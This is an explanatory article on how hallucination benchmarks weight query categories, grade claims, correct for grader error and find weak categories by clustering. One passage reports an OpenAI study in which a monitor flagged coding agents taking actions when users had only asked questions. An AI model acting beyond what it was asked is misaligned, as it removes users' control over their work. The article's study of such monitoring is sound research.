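# Targeting hallucination benchmarks at the queries where models most often hallucinate

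## What a hallucination score measures, and why the mix of questions matters

A language model hallucinates when it presents as fact a claim that is false or that is not supported by the source it should rest on. In a typical case, described in OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the doctoral dissertation of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and got three different titles, all wrong. A reader cannot tell from the wording of such an answer that it is invented.

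Researchers measure how often this happens with a hallucination benchmark. They put a set of queries to a model, and a grader (a person, another model or a pipeline of programs) decides which claims in the answers are hallucinations. The result is a percentage, which developers publish beside their scores for mathematics and coding. This percentage depends on the queries as much as on the model. Almost any chatbot would score very badly on a test full of questions about obscure dissertations but nearly perfectly on a test about the capitals of Europe.

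### What counts as a hallucination

Researchers disagree about what the grader should count as a hallucination. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, gives the example of a model whose training data stop in September 2023. Late in 2024, a user asks it when the latest Summer Olympics took place, and it answers Tokyo, 2021. The answer is wrong because Paris held the Games in 2024. OpenAI's definition of hallucinations as plausible but false statements would include this answer. Bang and colleagues don't count it as a hallucination, because it agrees with the training data. They call it a failure of factuality, which they think needs its own benchmarks.

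Suppose a user supplies a document that says the 2024 Games took place on Mars, and asks where they took place according to the document. If the model answers Paris, the answer is true, but Bang and colleagues count it as a hallucination because it contradicts the document the user told the model to follow.

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term "hallucination" to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source text. Summarization researchers then used it for any statement that the document did not support, whether true or false. Once people began asking models questions without supplying a document, "the source" came to include the training data or the world at large, and many authors began using the word for any fluent falsehood.

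Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, agree with Bang and colleagues. They define hallucination as a lack of groundedness, meaning that neither what the model learned in training nor the documents it was given support the claim. They exclude errors caused by stale training data, a search tool that fetches the wrong page, or bad reasoning (their example is 1+1=3). The case for this narrower definition is that hallucination and missing knowledge have different remedies. Declining to answer when unsure reduces a model's hallucinations without adding to its knowledge, while a search tool can supply the missing knowledge.

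But few people outside a developer can inspect the training data. Bang and colleagues therefore write questions from Wikipedia and assume that every major model trained on it. Fan and colleagues object that a model may have learned something else from another source, so disagreement with a Wikipedia article is weak evidence of hallucination. They require the model to cite a source for each factual claim, then check that the source exists and supports the claim. Under that rule, a true statement with an invented reference counts as a hallucination. In both benchmarks the grader compares answers with outside documents, much as a grader of factual accuracy would, so the two camps differ less in practice than in their definitions. The distinction also matters little to a user who asks about the Olympics and gets the wrong answer, "Tokyo".

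Liu and colleagues ask the designer of a benchmark to specify what counts as true, which part of it the model can see, and which source prevails when two conflict. An answer hallucinates if at least one of its claims is false under those rules. In the Mars example, "Paris" is a hallucination if the document prevails over real-world facts, and correct otherwise.

Smaller grading rules also change scores. When a grader can't verify a claim, Liu and colleagues say it should be marked as unknown, but Bang and colleagues, on their short Wikipedia questions, count it as a hallucination because the question has an answer. *HalluScore* (2026) treats a wrong answer that expresses doubt as an ordinary error, but still counts an answer that relies on "many people believe" as a hallucination.

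### Claims, answers and abstentions

The claim-level rate is the share of checked factual claims that the grader marks as hallucinations. The response-level rate is the share of answers that contain at least one hallucination. If a model writes ten answers of ten claims each and gets five claims wrong, its claim-level rate is 5%. Its response-level rate is 50% if the errors are in five different answers, but 10% if they are all in one. Aigazine, a secondary source that summarizes an OpenAI system card (the technical report that accompanies a model), reports that 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were incorrect and 5.8% of its responses had at least one major error.

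Scores are harder to compare when models abstain, meaning they say they don't know or decline to give the fact. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI reports that gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of questions, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. The older o4-mini abstained on 1%, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. o4-mini is therefore slightly ahead on accuracy but hallucinates more, and the size of that gap depends on whether wrong answers are divided by all questions or only by those the model answered.

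OpenAI divides by all questions, as does *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026), a paper on getting models to hold back when unsure. Bang and colleagues divide by the questions that the model attempted. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a knowledge benchmark, divides by the questions that the model did not answer correctly, abstentions and partial answers included. Here are all three calculations on the SimpleQA figures:

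| Wrong answers as a share of | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| all questions | 26% | 75% |
| questions attempted | 54% | 76% |
| questions not answered correctly | 33% | 99% |

By the first and third measures, the older model is about three times as bad, and by the second it is 1.4 times as bad. The third is how often a model gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one, so a reader who takes it for the chance of meeting a falsehood will be badly misled. A model that answers 999 questions out of 1,000 correctly and gets the last one wrong has a hallucination rate of 100% by this measure.

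A model can also get a low rate on any of these measures by abstaining often. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), which quizzes models on entities from a knowledge graph, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave descriptions that matched the entity 38.8% of the time. Llama's hallucination rate was 30.0% and Gemma's was 58.7%, because Llama abstained on about 31% of the questions and Gemma on less than 3%. Three other models declined about half of all questions or more, which is safe but not very useful.

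### The score as a weighted average

A query category is a group of queries that share a property, such as their topic, the rarity of the fact they ask for, or a false premise. Each category has its own hallucination rate, the category rate. The score for a whole benchmark is a weighted average of the category rates:

$$H = \sum_k w_k h_k$$

Here $h_k$ is the rate in category $k$ and $w_k$ is that category's weight, where the weights sum to 1. A category's traffic share is the fraction of real use that falls in it. If the weights equal the traffic shares, $H$ is the natural rate, the rate across the queries people actually send.

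A hallucination score can depend heavily on how the tester weights different kinds of question. Suppose that 80% of a chatbot's traffic is everyday questions, 15% is requests for niche facts and 5% is requests for citations. The chatbot hallucinates in 2% of its answers to everyday questions, 20% of its answers about niche facts and 40% of its answers to citation requests. A tester who weights the categories by traffic would report a hallucination rate of 6.6%. A tester who weights everyday questions at 10% and the other two categories at 45% each would report 27.2%.

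| Query category | Category rate | Traffic share | Adds to natural rate | Weight in targeted test | Adds to targeted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 2% | 80% | 1.6 points | 10% | 0.2 points |
| Niche facts | 20% | 15% | 3.0 points | 45% | 9.0 points |
| Requests for citations | 40% | 5% | 2.0 points | 45% | 18.0 points |
| Total | | 100% | **6.6%** | 100% | **27.2%** |

The model is the same in both columns and would give the same answers. The second tester's score is four times as high because it comes from a targeted benchmark, which gives hallucination-prone queries more than their share of traffic, either by drawing more queries from those categories or by counting them more heavily. Both scores are correct, but 27.2% is not the chance that a user's next answer contains a hallucination.

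Every benchmark weights its categories of queries, whether or not anyone chose the weights. Averaging over all queries weights each category by the number of queries it contains. Fan and colleagues average the hallucination rates from four domains (law, research, medicine and coding), so each domain gets a quarter of the weight. Their average also mixes units, because they grade coding by the response and the other domains by the claim. For their short questions, Bang and colleagues drew 500 Wikipedia pages from each of ten difficulty levels, so the most obscure pages count as much as the best known.

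When hallucination rates are calculated per claim, answer length can also affect how much each category counts. If the grader pools all claims, each category is weighted by its share of the claims, so a category that invites long answers gains weight even if its number of queries stays the same. Fan and colleagues limit this effect by checking at most five claims from each answer.

### Different purposes, different weights

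The right weights depend on what the score is for. A company that wants to know how often its users encounter hallucinations needs the natural rate, which requires a representative sample, with each category appearing in proportion to its share of traffic. That rate applies only to the stream of traffic the sample represents. If the chatbot from the example were used in a law firm where 60% of queries ask for citations and the rest are split evenly between niche facts and everyday questions, its natural rate would be 28.4%, higher than its score on the targeted test.

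A representative sample doesn't suit engineers who want to find a weak point and check whether they have fixed it. Out of 1,000 queries, it would contain 50 requests for citations and about 20 hallucinated answers to them, too few to learn much from. A targeted test of the same size would contain 450 such requests and about 180 hallucinated answers, if the tester sets the weights through the number of queries. If the engineers halve the hallucination rate on citations, the natural rate falls from 6.6% to 5.6%, while the targeted score falls from 27.2% to 18.2%.

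OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of this kind, built from ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. It reports how often the new model makes any error and how often it repeats the flagged one. OpenAI expects these rates to be far higher than those in production and warns readers not to treat them as production rates. Tests of hallucination detectors also need enough examples. *K-FinHallu* (2026), a Korean benchmark for detectors in finance, uses deliberately planted hallucinations of five types because those that models produce unprompted are spread very unevenly across the types.

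When a benchmark is used to track a model across versions, the query weights need not resemble real traffic, but the weights, queries and grader must all stay the same. A developer can then learn something from the direction of change alone. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that an October update to GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, raised factual error rates on all six of OpenAI's metrics. OpenAI showed the rates only in a chart, without exact figures in the text, but a rise in all six is decent evidence that the update made the model less accurate.

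Comparing models is harder, because the ranking can depend on the weights. Suppose the chatbot from the example has a rival with rates of 5% on everyday questions, 15% on niche facts and 25% on citations. The rival's natural rate is 7.5% and its targeted score is 18.5%, so it loses on ordinary traffic but wins the targeted test comfortably. The weights can also affect how real models rank. In the results of Fan and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search has the lowest average, but GPT-5.2-thinking with web search does better on coding. The ranking is independent of the weights only when one model has the lower rate in every category. Otherwise, a buyer should want weights that match the intended use. A public leaderboard serves many uses, so it should at least fix its weights before anyone has seen the results and publish the category rates so that readers can apply their own weights.

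Public comparisons often fall short of that. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, tracked revisions to the launch post for GPT-6 Astra. Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back, while the rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. Astra's rate was therefore about a third of Sol's in one version and about a fifth in the other. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations carry noise of a few percentage points and that it had made fixes to give its best estimates. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy pointed out to her that the system card does not give the number of test items in the internal hallucination benchmark. Without the items or their categories, readers cannot tell what kinds of questions the percentage averages over.

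The choice of formula can also change which model leads. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) called Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate, citing its leading score of 54 on the AA-Omniscience index. That index runs from -100 to 100, adds points for correct answers, subtracts them for hallucinations and leaves abstentions at zero, so a model can raise its score by answering more questions correctly. The hallucination rate leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* puts another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, first at 4% and Carbon second at 11%.

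## Collecting answers and checking them for hallucinations

Before weighting a benchmark toward the queries that cause hallucinations, a tester has to estimate how often the model hallucinates on each category of query, by collecting queries, running the model on them and grading the answers. A poor choice of queries can leave out the worst categories, and an unreliable grader can make a category where the model rarely hallucinates look like one of the worst.

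### Where the queries come from

Production logs, a developer's record of what its users asked, are the only source that shows the real mix of queries. However, they over-represent the needs of satisfied users. For example, a lawyer who gives up on a chatbot because it invented a case in its first answer leaves only one query in the log. Most logged queries are also routine, and few people outside the developer can see the logs.

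Conversations that users flagged contain more hallucinations per query, so OpenAI builds a test from them. But users flag only the errors they notice, and they notice errors about their own job or home town more easily than errors about unfamiliar subjects. Flagged conversations therefore over-represent familiar topics and obvious mistakes.

Researchers outside the companies can use public chat collections. For *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025) started from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a million conversations that people had with chatbots between April and August 2023. They kept only English conversations with exactly two queries and two answers, and removed any that were toxic, had redacted names, or included a query shorter than 3 words or longer than 156. That left about 48,000. They then dropped the topic clusters that were mostly story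 writing or coding, because nobody can grade those objectively, which left about 25,600. From these they drew 400 conversations, taking a number from each cluster in proportion to its size and picking the ones nearest its center.

The 400 conversations may represent the 25,600 well, but those are less than 3% of the collection. The filters removed long conversations, code and most queries with a pasted document. Picking from the center of each cluster also favors typical queries over odd ones. Some users in such collections seem to be testing the chatbot. One of the paper's examples is a variant of the well-known puzzle about the price of a bat and a ball, and another begins "As a good person" and asks how to make amphetamines.

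A tester can also generate questions from documents. Fan and colleagues had GPT-5-mini write questions about research from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023. Half of the papers had between 5 and 30 citations, and half had more than 1,000. For medicine, the same model wrote exam-style questions from published guidelines. This method lets the tester choose how obscure the questions are and produce hundreds in a category that real users rarely ask about. But it over-represents neat questions with documented answers. One of the benchmark's questions asks how survival analysis methods "handle censored observations and incorporate explanatory variables", and most people don't type questions that way. Ren and colleagues object that prepared queries of this kind are too simple and too alike.

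They object more strongly to datasets in which researchers instruct a model to write false answers. Such a dataset can test a detector, but it can't show in which categories of query models hallucinate most often, because the instruction rather than the query caused the hallucinations.

A sensible tester would combine logs with generated questions. Only logs can supply each category's share of traffic. Generated questions can add to a rare category, as long as someone first compares them with the real queries in that category.

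### Grading claim by claim

Long answers mix true and false statements, so most graders split them into claims. The grader for *HALLUHARD*, the benchmark in which Fan and colleagues make models cite their sources, works in five steps:

1. **Extract claims.** A language model picks out factual claims that come with a citation. In the legal domain, its instructions exclude expressions of uncertainty and references that the answer merely lists.
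2. **Plan searches.** A planning model writes a search query for each claim and receives five candidate sources through Serper, a service that returns Google results. If the evidence is too thin, it rewrites the query and tries again, up to five times.
3. **Fetch full texts.** In each round the grader typically opens up to two web pages and one PDF.
4. **Select passages.** A program cuts the texts into blocks. An embedding model, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning, keeps the most relevant blocks, up to about 1,500 words.
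5. **Give a verdict.** The grader decides whether the cited source exists and whether it supports the claim. If either test fails, the claim is a hallucination. If the grader can't decide, it passes the claim to a model that can browse the web freely.

One model answer stated that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA. The paper is real and the citation is correct, so the claim passes the first test, but it fails the second because SimpleQA's questions were meant to have answers that don't change over time.

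Most hallucinations in the benchmark are content failures. When GPT-5.2-thinking answered research questions with web search, 6.4% of its claims failed the reference check and 51.6% failed the content check.

The first step leaves a gap because the grader never checks claims that have no citation. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection to citation checking in general, and adds that a cited source may itself be outdated or disputed, so a claim can match its source and still be wrong. *DeepFact* therefore checks claims against the wider scientific literature, which takes longer.

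SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), an earlier grader released with the 2024 benchmark LongFact, also extracts claims and searches for evidence. It runs five searches for each claim, using earlier results to write each new query, and then decides whether the results support the claim. But it reads only the snippets on the search results page, which are enough to check a fact from the first paragraph of an encyclopedia article but often too little to check a detail on page 40 of a report.

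In an example from Fan and colleagues, a model cited a long review article for the claim that hypothetical particles called leptoquarks can contribute to a rare decay. SAFE marked the claim as unsupported because the snippets it retrieved described the review in general terms. The *HALLUHARD* grader opened the review and found the supporting passage. The opposite error also happens, when a vaguely worded snippet seems to confirm a false claim.

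For code, Fan and colleagues instead give the grader, GPT-5-mini with web search, the whole response. A grader that extracted only a call to `clean_rows` and searched the web for it would find nothing and report a hallucination, even if the answer had defined that function ten lines earlier. The grader checks for packages that don't exist, imports that fail, and calls to nonexistent functions or arguments, such as `pandas.read_jsonl`. One such error is enough to mark the response as hallucinated.

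### How often graders agree with people

To check their grader, Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students extract and label the claims in ten responses to research questions. They compared three automatic graders with the labels on which the students settled:

| Comparison | Does the source exist as cited? | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| One human with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
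| *HALLUHARD* grader with humans | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI model with web search, with humans | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE with humans | 94.0% | 81.8% |

The *HALLUHARD* grader agrees most closely with the humans on whether the source supports the claim, and it costs about a third as much as the OpenAI model. But the ten responses yielded only about 120 claims, so its six-point lead over SAFE amounts to about seven claims. Each percentage in the last column has a margin of error of roughly plus or minus five to seven points, and probably more, since results for claims from the same response tend to be correlated. Fan and colleagues also examined the individual disagreements, which gives better evidence than these percentages that full texts help. In half of the cases where their grader judged the content correctly and SAFE did not, SAFE had too little text to judge the claim.

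One annotator also reviewed 100 graded claims from the legal domain and agreed with the grader on 94% of the references and 86% of the content. This check covers a second domain, but the annotator was reviewing the grader's existing verdicts, which makes agreement more likely.

Agreement rates also don't show whether a grader's errors are too strict or too lenient. The *HALLUHARD* grader sometimes makes both kinds. It was too strict when it rejected a real article because the citation gave the pages as 637–644 and the article ends on page 645. It was too lenient when it accepted a general rule about puns in trademarks that the cited court opinion never states. Strict errors raise the reported hallucination rate and lenient ones lower it, so two graders that agree with humans equally often can produce quite different rates.

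### How grader error creates false bad categories

Two numbers describe a grader's errors. Its sensitivity, $s$, is the share of real hallucinations that it flags. Its false-positive rate, $f$, is the share of sound claims that it flags by mistake. If the true hallucination rate in a category is $h$, the grader will report

$$h_{\text{obs}} = h\,s + (1-h)\,f$$

In a category where 10% of claims are hallucinations, a grader with a sensitivity of 90% flags 9 of the 10 hallucinations in 100 claims. If its false-positive rate is 5%, it also flags 4.5 of the 90 sound claims, and the category's measured rate is 13.5%. If its false-positive rate is 20%, it flags 18 sound claims, and the measured rate is 27%. A tester who sees these rates for two different categories will naturally put more weight on the one at 27%, though the model hallucinates equally often in both.

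Grader errors do less damage if $s$ and $f$ are the same in every category. The observed rate then still rises with the true rate, so the worst category stays at the top of the list, although the gaps between categories shrink. With a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%, true rates of 2% and 40% appear as 6.7% and 39%. If the grader is worse at some topics than at others, the ranking itself can be wrong.

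One would expect this on niche topics, because evidence about them is hard to find. A grader that finds no evidence for a true claim is likely to mark it as unsupported. In the legal check, the grader's errors about references most often occurred because the search returned too little. For instance, an answer cited a real decision of a US appeals court, *Chapa v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The grader found the decision online but could not confirm the volume and page numbers, and marked the reference as ungrounded.

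In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy depends on search. They had an automated fact-checker check 293 claims twice, first by searching a small store that held little besides the relevant evidence, then by searching about twenty million Wikipedia passages or a large archive of web pages. With the same model and claims, accuracy was 17 to 29 points lower in the larger search. More elaborate search strategies did not recover the lost accuracy. For the claims that needed web pages, the drop was associated with failure to find the pages that human fact-checkers had cited.

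Missing evidence isn't the only cause. In the easy condition, the fact-checker wrongly answered "not enough information" on 34 claims that the evidence settled, even though it had the complete evidence for 33 of them. The model itself gave that answer in 15 of the 33 cases. In the other 18, it reached a definite verdict, but the system's validation rules overturned it. The main tests used a fairly small model with 9 billion parameters, but ten models from eight families showed the same two kinds of failure. If a grader counts "not enough information" as a hallucination, each such failure on a true claim becomes a false positive. A tester should therefore check whether the grader already had the evidence before paying for more searches.

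A category's measured hallucination rate can be too low if the grader is lenient, or too high if it is strict. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, Ravikumar (2026) asked four models to recommend films, local businesses and toys from three catalogs, and counted any title missing from the catalog as a hallucination. The usual way to check is with a program that compares the words in the titles. On a sample of recommended toys, the program matched 93.8% of titles to the catalog and a human annotator matched 48.9%, which put the hallucination rate at about 6% by the program's count and 51% by the human's. The program had accepted any title that contained all the words of a shorter catalog entry, and a catalog of 890,000 toys has many short entries.

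### Where graders do worst

Ravikumar replaced the program with a language model, which did much better overall. It still erred on 2.3% of the films, which had the fewest hallucinations, 7.5% of the businesses, and 21.8% of the toys, which had the most. On the toys, its false positives and false negatives nearly cancelled out, so the hallucination rate it reported was only 1.3 percentage points from the human grader's. This was partly luck, because the balance depends on the true rate. The same grader would be further off on a model that hallucinated much less.

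Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that a grader's quality varies widely with the school subject and with the model whose answers it grades. He summarizes a grader by $s - f$, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags at random. When Gemma 4 31B graded the answers of a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, it scored 0.64 in mathematics and 0.18 in biology. On another model's biology answers, it scored 0.53. These were exam questions with answer keys, so the figures may not carry over to claims in long answers, but they suggest that a tester can't measure a grader on one subject and model and assume the result holds for others.

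Accuracy also depends on the kind of text being checked. For *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) collected summaries on which popular hallucination detectors disagreed and had people label them. The best detector had a balanced accuracy of only 58%, where guessing gives 50%, partly because Bao and colleagues deliberately left out the easy cases. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested newer graders on FaithBench and three other sets. With one prompt, OpenAI's o3-mini reached 83% on a set of summaries called RAGTruth, 76% on summaries of meetings and 63% on FaithBench.

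Tamber and colleagues then showed the grader other summaries of the same article, together with their human labels. Its balanced accuracy on FaithBench rose to 84%. It flagged 322 of the 396 hallucinated summaries (81%) and 27 of the 203 sound ones (13%). With these error rates, a category with a true hallucination rate of 10% would still appear to have a rate of 20%. The method also works only for articles whose summaries people have already labeled, so it suits a fixed benchmark better than a search for new categories where models often hallucinate.

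In some fields, human annotators often disagree about whether a claim is factual. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) measures their agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.57 in the life sciences and 0.06 in the arts and humanities. The three annotators who labeled everyday chatbot conversations for Ren and colleagues reached 0.59. Where kappa is close to zero, no grader can be accurate, because there is no settled answer to match. A high hallucination rate in such a category may mostly mean that the claims are open to dispute.

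Benchmark developers can also end up excluding topics that are hard to grade. In a pilot for FaithBench, annotators struggled with passages about European sports because they didn't know the terminology, so the team removed those passages. This kept the labels reliable but excluded a topic that models might struggle with too.

### Correcting the rates

If the tester knows $s$ and $f$, the formula for the observed rate can be turned around:

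$$h = \frac{h_{\text{obs}} - f}{s - f}$$

For the category with a measured rate of 27%, this gives a corrected rate of (0.27 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20), or 10%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for AI graders, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula.

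In practice nobody knows $s$ and $f$, so people must label a sample of the claims that the grader has judged. In one example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 labels are enough for a confidence interval 10 points wide. That example is favorable because the corrected accuracy is zero and the part of the interval below zero is cut off.

For the two categories above, the standard variance formulas give the following numbers of labels needed for a margin of ±5 points. The formulas assume that the tester draws the labeled claims at random from each category and that the grader has judged a very large number of claims.

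| Method | Labels if false-positive rate is 5% | Labels if false-positive rate is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 110 | 480 |
| Human labels alone, ignoring the grader | 140 | 140 |
| Human labels adjusted by the grader (PPI++) | 60 | 110 |

With the worse grader, the correction needs more than three times as many labels as counting hallucinations by hand, because dividing by $s - f$ magnifies any error in the estimates. The third method, PPI++, starts with the hallucination rate in the human-labeled sample and adjusts it if the grader flags claims more or less often in the full test than in the sample. The adjustment gives little weight to a poor grader. In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ stayed reliable as the graders got worse, but the Rogan–Gladen correction did not.

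Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction because PPI++ can be biased if the labeled sample has a different mix of claims from the test. This is a fair objection when the labeled sample comes from elsewhere, but it matters little when the tester draws that sample at random from the category being tested, as a search for categories with high hallucination rates requires anyway.

The older correction's one attraction is that a tester could estimate $s$ and $f$ once and reuse them for every category or model. But that works only if they stay the same, and the results from Ravikumar and Fiedler show that they often don't. Fiedler reused one set of estimates to compare two models and in one case picked the wrong winner, with a confidence interval that excluded the true value. Very small samples are also unreliable. Ravikumar had only three hallucinated film titles among his labels,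 and three of his four corrected rates for films were below zero.

About 100 labels per category is therefore a reasonable minimum for a margin of 5 points with PPI++, if the grader may be weak. The two students in the *HALLUHARD* check needed about ten hours for about 120 claims, so each category would take a long day. A tester with thirty categories could start with those at the top of the list, where false alarms would distort the weights most. But a lenient grader can leave a category with many hallucinations at the bottom, so it is also worth collecting a few dozen labels from the other categories.

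All of these methods treat the human labels as the truth, which is doubtful for difficult claims. Huang and colleagues asked specialists with PhD-level training to check claims in research reports from their own fields, and hid among them some claims already known to be right or wrong. The specialists judged only 60.8% of these hidden claims correctly. Four out of five contained a planted error, so even if the specialists misjudged every sound claim, they must also have missed at least about 24% of the planted errors.

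Studies that rechecked disputed verdicts found something similar. In *NewsBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI news reporting, a fact-checker reviewed more than 200 claims that an AI grader had marked false and experts had marked true. The fact-checker found that the grader was right or the claim was ambiguous in 60% of these cases. For *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026), two annotators reviewed a sample of apparent errors by fact-checking systems and attributed 38% of them to wrong or debatable labels. When people miss hallucinations that the grader catches, the grader's false-positive rate looks higher than it is, and correcting for that rate makes hallucinations in the category look rarer than they are.

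Huang and colleagues had more success when they had experts settle disagreements between an AI checker and the existing labels. Whenever the checker disagreed with a label, it had to present its evidence, and an expert decided whether that evidence justified changing the label. After four rounds, accuracy on the hidden claims had risen from 60.8% to 90.9%. Because experts review only disagreements, an error that the expert and the checker share goes unnoticed unless it is in one of the hidden claims.

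## Sorting hallucinations into categories of query

Once the answers are graded, a tester can look for the kinds of query that lead a model to hallucinate by comparing the hallucination rate in each category. Calculating that rate requires sorting the correct answers into categories as well as the hallucinated ones. The hallucinated answers alone show only which categories are common among them, and a category may be common just because it contains many queries.

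Ni, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions*, put 2,075 mental health queries to Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta. Annotators marked each answer that contained a wrong clinical statement or an invented resource. These five topics had the most hallucinated answers:

| Topic | Queries | Hallucinated answers | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
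| Depression | 348 | 26 | 7.5% |
| Anxiety | 300 | 25 | 8.3% |
| Medication | 174 | 19 | 10.9% |
| Treatment approaches | 272 | 18 | 6.6% |
| Finding professional care | 155 | 15 | 9.7% |

Queries about depression produced the most hallucinations, but only because the test contained twice as many of them as queries about medication. Medication queries had the highest hallucination rate, followed by queries about finding professional care, which produced the fewest hallucinations in this table.

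Hallucination counts are useful to a company with a representative sample of queries, because they show where its users encounter the most hallucinations. Here, the researchers generated the queries, so the counts mostly reflect how many they generated on each topic. A set of conversations that users flagged as wrong is even harder to interpret, because it contains no correct answers for comparison. The tester can fix this by sorting a random sample of all traffic into the same categories, which shows how common each category is among ordinary queries.

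A useful category must also be recognizable before the model answers. For example, benchmark designers can draw queries from "requests for a citation with page numbers" but not from "answers with invented page numbers," which describes a failure.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a similar grouping exercise for misaligned behavior by coding agents, not hallucination. OpenAI took unfinished coding sessions from its own staff's use, had GPT-5.5 and its predecessor each continue them, and used an automated monitor to flag bad behavior. It then grouped the flagged sessions by both the user's situation and the model's harmful action. After human review, the groups covered 86.4% of the flags. Some groups, such as taking action when the user had only asked a question, were significantly more frequent with GPT-5.5.

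Because both models continued the same sessions, OpenAI could compare their counts directly. The counts alone can't show which situations are riskiest, since that also depends on how often each situation arose without a flag. The 86.4% is only the share of flags that fitted into some group, and a few broad groups could cover nearly all of them.

### Categories fixed in advance

The simplest method is to list the categories first and then measure the hallucination rate in each. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *PRISM* with 9,448 questions and 24 models. They used four main types of failure (missing knowledge, wrong knowledge, faulty reasoning and failure to follow instructions), split into 65 subtasks.

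Choosing the categories before testing prevents anyone from drawing them around a model's errors afterwards, and it means every model is tested on the same categories. But a fixed list can't reveal a weakness that its designers didn't think of, and it also determines what counts as a hallucination. In *PRISM*, using a comma when the user has forbidden commas raises a model's hallucination rate. Questions about reasoning and instructions make up 58% of the benchmark, so a tester interested in false claims would do better to look only at the two knowledge types.

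Categories that seem sensible may also fit the model's behavior badly. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a benchmark for hallucinations in code, divides 270 prompts into 24 subcategories. One dimension of its taxonomy is groundedness, but the ranking of subcategories by hallucination rate across 17 models did not follow that dimension. Results also varied between prompts in the same subcategory. Of the ten prompts about nonexistent Rust packages, six led to hallucinations in at least 16 of the models, and the other four did so in fewer.

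### Clustering similar queries

A tester who has no list of categories can create one by clustering queries whose answers have already been graded for hallucination. An embedding model turns each query into numbers that reflect its meaning, and a clustering algorithm uses them to group similar queries. The tester calculates the hallucination rate in each group, and a person or a language model reads the groups with the highest rates and writes a description of each.

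Researchers developed this approach for image classifiers, where they call it slice discovery. A standard example is a program that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Most patients with a collapsed lung in its training images had already been treated with a chest drain, so the program learned to look for the drain and missed untreated patients. Its overall accuracy looked good, and the data had no label marking the untreated patients as a group.

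Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) built Domino, a tool to find such groups. Domino embeds the images in a space shared with text. It then clusters them using the embeddings, the classifier's predictions and the true labels, to find similar images that the classifier gets wrong in the same way. Finally, it picks the phrase whose embedding best matches each group.

To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues created 1,235 test cases, each combining a dataset, a model and at least one planted group on which the model did badly, for instance because that group was rare in training. They ran Domino on one part of the data and checked on another part whether its groups matched the planted ones. Domino found 36% of the planted groups, while earlier methods found less than a quarter, and it named the group exactly in 35% of the test cases.

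The best tool of 2022 therefore missed nearly two thirds of the weaknesses its makers knew were there. It was tested on images and brain recordings, and text embeddings have improved since, so the figure is a poor estimate of the share of hallucination-prone categories a tester would miss today. It still suggests that finding no bad categories by clustering is only weak evidence that the model has none.

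Clustering also depends on what the embedding captures, which for text is mostly the topic. "Who was the first man to walk on the Moon?" and "Who was the first woman to walk on the Moon?" would probably have similar embeddings, although only the second has a false premise. If a model fails on false premises, its failures would then be spread over dozens of topics, none with an especially high failure rate.

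### Searching a tree for weak branches

The number of clusters is another difficulty. With ten clusters, a bad category can disappear inside a large group that does well on average. With 500, each group is too small to judge. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, avoid choosing one number by building a tree, from the whole benchmark at the root to single questions at the leaves:

1. A language model describes the skill that each question tests, without mentioning the question's specific content.
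2. An embedding model converts these descriptions into numbers.
3. A clustering algorithm splits the questions into groups, splits each group again, and continues down to single questions. At each split, the program tries several numbers of groups and keeps the one that separates them best.
4. Working from the bottom up, a language model writes a description of each branch that covers the branches below it.

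The program then searches the tree from the root. At each branch, a binomial test checks whether accuracy is significantly below a threshold the tester chose. If the branch fails and all its sufficiently large sub-branches fail too, the program reports it as a weakness. Otherwise the search continues downward. If a model did badly on algebra as a whole but well on basic arithmetic operations, the program would move on to abstract algebra and report that instead.

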